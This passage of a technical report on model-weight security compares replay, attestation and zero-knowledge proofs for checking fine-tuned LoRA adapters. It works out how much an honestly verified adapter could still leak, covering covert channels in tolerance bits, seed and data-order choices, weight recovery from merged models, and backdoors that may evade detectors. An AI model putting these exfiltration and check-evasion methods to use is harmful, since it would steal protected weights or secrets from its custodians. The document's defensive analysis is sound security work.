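*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) presents proofs about the finished weights instead of the training. They show that the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version stays within a limit on size (norm), rank or number of changed weights (sparsity). For a 7-billion-weight model, generating the 3.8-megabyte proof took 8.2 minutes on one A100, and verifying it took 0.3 seconds.

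Such a proof doesn't show how the change was produced. A rank-8 change could come from training on the declared dialogues, from training on forbidden ones, or from a script that writes numbers directly into the matrices. Shang and Chen also point out that the proof doesn't certify the model's behaviour, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on that behaviour.

A custodian who has the adapter file rarely needs the proof. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the rank of their product can't exceed 8, and a script can calculate the size of the change in seconds. The proof would be more useful if a partner merged its adapter into a full model and refused to show the result.

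The size test also looks weaker than reported. Shang and Chen say that it rejects, with near certainty, any change more than 10% over the limit. The test adds up the changes with random signs, repeats this many times, and checks that every total stays below a threshold. By their formula, the threshold is several times larger than a typical total for a change at the limit, so a change 10% over the limit would seem to pass nearly every time.

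### Replay, attestation and proof compared

The costs below are for adapters of roughly the size in the earlier examples.

| | Replay | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The declared data and code lead to this adapter, exactly or within a tolerance | A known program made this adapter from the data it hashed | A declared computation on committed data leads to this adapter, usually in fixed-point arithmetic |
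| Whom the custodian must trust | Its own staff and machines | The chip makers, whoever has physical access, and the reviewers of the program | The designers and programmers of the proof system |
| Cost | A few dollars | Probably a few per cent more computing on one GPU | Weeks or months of GPU time, going by VeriLoRA |
| Who sees the data | The custodian, unless the replay runs in a TEE | Nobody outside the TEE, unless the researcher shares them | Only the prover |

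Attestation does not detect hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate of silent data corruption, where a chip returns a wrong number without warning, at about one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The TEE would still sign the faulty adapter, but an exact replay would expose the difference. The risk is negligible for a run of under an hour, but the larger LoRA run in the previous section, at 194 to 556 GPU-hours, would have a 0.2% to 6% chance of such a fault.

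None of the three methods would expose dialogues that the researcher generated with a forbidden adapter.

### Which method suits which arrangement

Replay fits best when the researcher works interactively inside the custodian's enclave, because an attestation of her session would mostly show that she had terminal access. If her data are confidential, the replay can run in a TEE. Before releasing the data, she can check the TEE's attestation to make sure the program doesn't copy them. The custodian might also offer an attested training job for the final run, once she has finished experimenting.

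If the run takes place in a partner's data centre, the custodian should ask for an attestation if the machines support it. Attestation adds little overhead and can keep the data private. Its main weakness is that the partner has physical access to the hardware. If the partner is willing to share the data, the custodian can also replay the run on its own machines, so a forger would have to defeat both checks. A zero-knowledge proof makes sense only if the custodian can't trust the partner's hardware and can't see the data. The partner can act as the prover because it already holds a copy of the base model. A researcher working in the custodian's enclave would have to generate the proof on the custodian's machines, so her data would have little protection from the custodian unless those machines used a TEE.

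If the custodian ran the job itself, it can rely on the file hash it logged and doesn't need these methods for its own decision. It may still have to convince someone else, such as a regulator or a researcher who doubts that it used her settings. An attestation would help, but a sceptic could object that the custodian owns the machine and could have tampered with it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids that problem and keeps the weights secret, but existing systems may reveal the model's architecture, which a developer may also want to protect. For a single adapter, letting the sceptic's engineer supervise a replay on the custodian's premises would probably be easier.

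## What can a correctly verified adapter still give away?

Replay, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can each show that an adapter came from its declared run. But an honestly declared run can still put something into the adapter that should have stayed in the enclave, such as part of the base model or confidential training text. The possible damage depends partly on how much information an adapter can hold.

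### How much fits in an adapter

An adapter can't give away more data than its file can hold. The rank-16 adapter from the cost example has 6.8 million weights, which take up 13.6 megabytes at two bytes each. A script that writes numbers straight into the file can use all of that space, but training stores much less data in it.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a set of 2,048, so it contained 64 · 11 = 704 bits. A model that predicts a sequence better needs fewer bits to describe it. If the adapted model needs only 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404, because random tokens have no pattern it could have learned instead.

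LoRA adapters on a model with 2.2 million weights stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, the larger with 1.5 billion weights, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight. At 2 bits per weight, the example adapter would hold 1.7 megabytes, though it might hold less because it changes only attention matrices. On the smaller Qwen model, an adapter on the attention matrices stored 0.53 bits per weight, while one of similar size on the other large matrices stored 2.27.

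Tan and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the amounts were still rising when training stopped. They tested no model near the size of a leading closed one. Ordinary text can also be compressed much more than random tokens. According to earlier work cited in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), language models can compress Wikipedia to about a tenth of its size. At that ratio, 1.7 megabytes could hold 17 megabytes of text, or a few dozen novels.

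### When the declared code copies the weights

A declared script or loss function that copies base weights into the adapter passes replay and would also pass attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. Only the list of accepted training methods stops such an export.

The list also has to cover how an adapter is constructed. *LoREnc* (2026) describes a scheme for protecting models from unauthorised use in which the adapters contain a key to the protected base model. Anyone who obtained such an adapter could compromise both the adapter and the base model, so the scheme encrypts the adapters too. If a custodian protected its model this way but exported an adapter without encrypting it, it could lose the base model even though the researcher had done nothing wrong.

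### When the data contain the secret

Training with an approved loss function will also store secrets in the adapter if the training data contain them. Tan and colleagues planted random codes in a set of 2,000 training prompts and trained on the set for three epochs. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes.

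If the secret is about the base model, it matters where the dataset was made. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which is about models that update their own weights, proves that if released weights depend on some facts only through a message, they can't contain more information about those facts than the message has bits. A researcher who writes her dataset outside the enclave can include only what she already knows about the base model, so the dataset itself leaks nothing new. A script that generates data inside the enclave, with access to the weights, could put far more information about the base model into the data.

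The custodian can therefore require the researcher to commit to her data before she gets access, and to derive the seed from that data. But researchers often have good reasons to create data inside the enclave, for instance to train a model on its own corrected answers. The custodian could then approve the script that generates the data and rerun it, as it would for the training.

Settings can carry information in the same way, though much less of it. A learning rate can convey up to 32 bits if the researcher may set it to any 32-bit number, but at most three bits if she has to choose from eight approved values.

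Training data may also contain the secrets of other people, such as patients. In the planted-code experiment, the adapter stored 4.5 of an eight-digit code's 26.4 bits when the code appeared once in the dataset, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. Removing duplicates is therefore an easy precaution, although it won't protect a record completely.

Reinforcement learning stored none of the planted codes, because the model almost never guessed one and so was hardly ever rewarded for doing so. The training did store some information about answers that the model often produced itself, which is less reassuring if the custodian wants to protect the base model's own outputs.

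Even an adapter that contains no recoverable record can reveal which dataset the researcher used, as Rane's tests with known datasets showed.

A truthfully declared dataset can also teach the model a backdoor. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines only the weights and made no errors on unseen adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A custodian could run a similar check on every export, though it may work less well on adapters trained to evade it.

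### Choosing which run to export

A researcher who has trained several adapters honestly can convey a little information by her choice of which one to export. With N finished runs, the choice conveys at most

log₂ N bits

A trainer who chooses which of twenty runs to export can convey 4.3 bits through that choice. A million runs would give her only 20, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of runs. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset, but the trainer still chooses a 32-bit number that goes into it, which can convey at most 32 bits, or four bytes. If the custodian chooses the number instead, the trainer can only discard runs and ask for new ones, so the same logarithmic limit applies.

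The data order would be a much bigger opening if she could choose it freely. There are 16,000! ways to arrange 16,000 dialogues, and

log₂(16,000!) ≈ 200,000 bits

which is about 25 kilobytes. Deriving the order from the seed cuts this to the four bytes of the number she chooses. She might also pick which dialogues to include. Choosing 16,000 out of 20,000 conveys up to about 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, unless she has to commit to the selection before she gets access.

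### Small changes that the tolerance allows

If the custodian accepts a small difference between the replayed weights and the researcher's, she can change her file within that tolerance after training. One free bit in each of the 6.8 million weights makes

6.8 million / 8 = 0.85 megabytes

32-bit numbers can leave much more room. A total tolerance of 0.01, spread evenly over all the weights, lets each one move by about 0.000004 in either direction. For a weight of around 0.01, that range contains about 8,000 different 32-bit numbers, which gives 13 free bits per weight, or 11 megabytes in all. In a 16-bit file, neighbouring numbers are further apart than the permitted movement, so most weights would have to stay as they are.

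A stricter tolerance reduces the room for hidden information but doesn't eliminate it. The same is true when a custodian checks a model's answers instead of its weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) derives limits on how many bits a dishonest server could get past such a check, and those limits are above zero.

The custodian can also erase the part of the file that would hold small changes. In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) hid malware in the low-order bits of four models that classify text or images. They then overwrote the lowest 19 of the 32 bits in every targeted weight with a pattern that didn't depend on the hidden content. Afterwards, attempts to read the malware did no better than guessing, and the models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Rounding the weights to 8 bits worked about as well. Adding random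 noise was unreliable, and brief further fine-tuning didn't reduce recovery to chance either.

The overwriting is certain to work only for the bits it replaces. Foundjem and colleagues tested whole models, not adapters. Rounding is less certain to work, because a tiny change can still alter how a weight near the midpoint between two rounded values is rounded.

If the custodian compares only the product BA, the researcher has some additional freedom in choosing B and A. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) points out that infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same LoRA update. For a rank-16 adapter, the choice of pair leaves 16 · 16 = 256 free numbers per adapted matrix. The example adapter changes 64 matrices, which gives 16,384 free numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. Before release, the custodian could convert the pairs to a standard form that is the same for all equivalent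 pairs, as *W2T* does.

### Releasing the custodian's own copy

A simpler solution would be to release the custodian's copy of the adapter instead of the researcher's, though no custodian or published scheme appears to have adopted this. The custodian gets its own copy during replay, when it re-derives the adapter from the base model. The researcher's file can then stay in the enclave, along with anything she hid within the tolerance. The two files may still differ slightly, but those differences come from the custodian's hardware, so she can't use them to send a message.

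This also means that the custodian no longer depends on the comparison's tolerance to decide what is safe to release, because it knows where its own copy came from even if the researcher's file doesn't match it. A mismatch still suggests that the researcher declared something wrongly, and she learns from it that the released adapter may not be the one she studied.

The replay has to cover the whole run, because if the custodian starts from a checkpoint the researcher supplied, anything she hid there could end up in the released copy. In reinforcement learning, the saved answers pose a similar problem, so the custodian would have to regenerate them itself.

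For a short run, releasing the custodian's copy instead of her own places only a small extra burden on the researcher. She should repeat her main tests on that copy before its release, since her published results will refer to it. After a long run without exact replay, the copy may behave noticeably differently from hers. With exact replay the two files are identical, so releasing the custodian's has no drawback.

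The custodian's copy still contains anything the declared code, data and settings put there, and the few bits conveyed by the choice of run. It also contains whatever honest training reveals about the base model.

### What honest training reveals about the base model

Every gradient depends on the base weights. For one training example and one adapted matrix, and leaving out the fixed scaling factor, the gradient for B is

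u · (Ax)ᵀ

where x is the input that reaches the layer and u describes how a change in the layer's output would affect the loss. The layers below determine x, and the layers above help to determine u. The finished adapter adds up thousands of such terms, so it must contain some information about the base model. It's unclear how much of that anyone could extract.

The clearest evidence of danger concerns merged models, where someone has added BA to the base weights and saved the sum. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that base weights can be recovered almost exactly from several merged LoRA models with the same base. Five were enough for an image classifier, and recovering Mistral 7B's weights took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs. The method separates the large part that the models share from the low-rank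 part that differs. It doesn't work on adapters alone, because their files don't contain the shared part. A custodian should therefore export only the adapter, not a merged model.

No published study appears to have recovered base weights from unmerged adapters, which may be because it's hard or because nobody has seriously tried. The nearest theory is in Milli, Schmidt and colleagues' *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), which shows that gradients can reveal a model in far fewer queries than its answers can. For a linear model, a single gradient is the list of weights. For a two-layer network with d input values, asking for gradients reduces the number of queries by a factor of about d.

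That result is only an analogy, because Milli and colleagues used gradients with respect to the model's inputs, whereas an adapter accumulates gradients with respect to its own weights. They also chose the inputs and saw each gradient separately. The researcher chooses her data too, but she exports only the combined result of all the steps. Very short runs deserve more suspicion because they combine fewer gradients. After one step of plain gradient descent, B is just a scaled gradient, and *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2022) shows that a single gradient can be enough to reconstruct the training examples under certain conditions. The optimizer state should also stay in the enclave, because it consists of running averages of recent gradients.

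The adapter's small size gives some reassurance that the base model's weights can't be fully recovered from it. Even if every number in the adapter supplied a usable equation about the base model, there would be only 6.8 million equations for 8 billion unknown weights.

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) includes a much stricter definition, under which a release is secure if an attacker can't tell which of two possible original models it came from. An ordinary adapter would probably fail, since someone with both candidates could load the adapter into each and see where it worked better. But failing this test only means the adapter reveals something about its base, which could be as little as one bit.

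### Why a small file can still be valuable

The base model takes up 16 gigabytes, so a 13.6-megabyte adapter can hold less than 0.1% of it. Someone who used every bit of each adapter for stolen weights would need about 1,200 exports to match the model's size. This limit holds no matter how they hide the information, but it depends heavily on the kind of adapter. The table below assumes two bytes per weight.

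| Adapter for the 8-billion-weight model | File size | Share of the base model | Exports needed to match its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, query and value matrices | 0.85 megabytes | 0.005% | About 19,000 |
| Rank 16, query and value matrices | 13.6 megabytes | 0.085% | About 1,200 |
| Rank 16, all layers | 88 megabytes | 0.55% | About 180 |
| Rank 256, all layers | 1.4 gigabytes | 8.8% | 12 |

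These numbers limit how much data can be stolen, but even a small theft can be valuable. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes, and a page describing an unpublished training method takes a few kilobytes. The smallest adapter could hold at least hundreds of copies of either. A size limit can't solve this, but the custodian can keep such material out of the enclave when the researcher doesn't need it.

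A small adapter can also be very useful to someone who already has most of a model. *Recover-LoRA* (2025) uses distillation to repair a model with corrupted weights. It trains an adapter to make the damaged model's predictions match those of the intact model, which restores much of the lost accuracy. A thief with a damaged or heavily compressed copy of a closed model might gain far more from such an adapter than its size suggests. Distillation is a standard method with many legitimate uses, so a custodian may well want it on the accepted list. The entry should then name the permitted teacher model and the frozen model the adapter may attach to.

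Rinberg and colleagues report what may be an even more extreme example, in which a small Claude model, Haiku, asked the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, and so received only ten bits of help. Haiku then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku previously couldn't, depending on the benchmark. Much of the improvement probably came from the extra reasoning, because Haiku did nearly as well on most benchmarks when it answered its own questions. The 72% also comes from a set of only 12 problems.

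### What export limits cost researchers

Limiting an adapter's rank reduces both its file size and how much information training can store in it. In Tan and colleagues' tests on the tiny model, going from rank 16 to rank 1 reduced the number of trained weights 16-fold and the stored information about 23-fold. Such a low rank may hardly hinder reinforcement learning, since Thinking Machines found that rank 1 was enough in its tests. A researcher who wants to teach the model a large body of new material will run into the limit much sooner. Allowing adapters only on attention matrices also reduces how much they can store, but they tend to learn less well.

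Lowering the precision of the weights is usually the least disruptive way to limit what an adapter can give away. Foundjem and colleagues' models kept their accuracy with 13 of the original 32 bits in each weight intact, which suggests that much of a 32-bit file is unnecessary for using a model. The lost precision may matter more to a researcher who wants to study the weights themselves, because rounding could erase the small differences she is looking for. She can measure those differences in the enclave before the custodian rounds the file, but that removes part of the reason for exporting it.

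A cap on the number of exports has to apply to all researchers combined. Sixty researchers with 20 exports each would reach the 1,200 needed to match the base model's size, and the custodian may not know which of them are working together. Counting total megabytes would be fairer than counting files, because one rank-256 adapter on all layers is as large as about 100 of the 13.6-megabyte ones.

Such a cap restricts some projects much more than others. A researcher who trains one adapter for a demonstration will hardly notice it. Someone studying how training varies from seed to seed may need 50 adapters from nearly identical runs. She could do most of the comparison in the enclave and export the averages and a few examples, but other researchers would then have to trust her summary or ask the custodian for access themselves.
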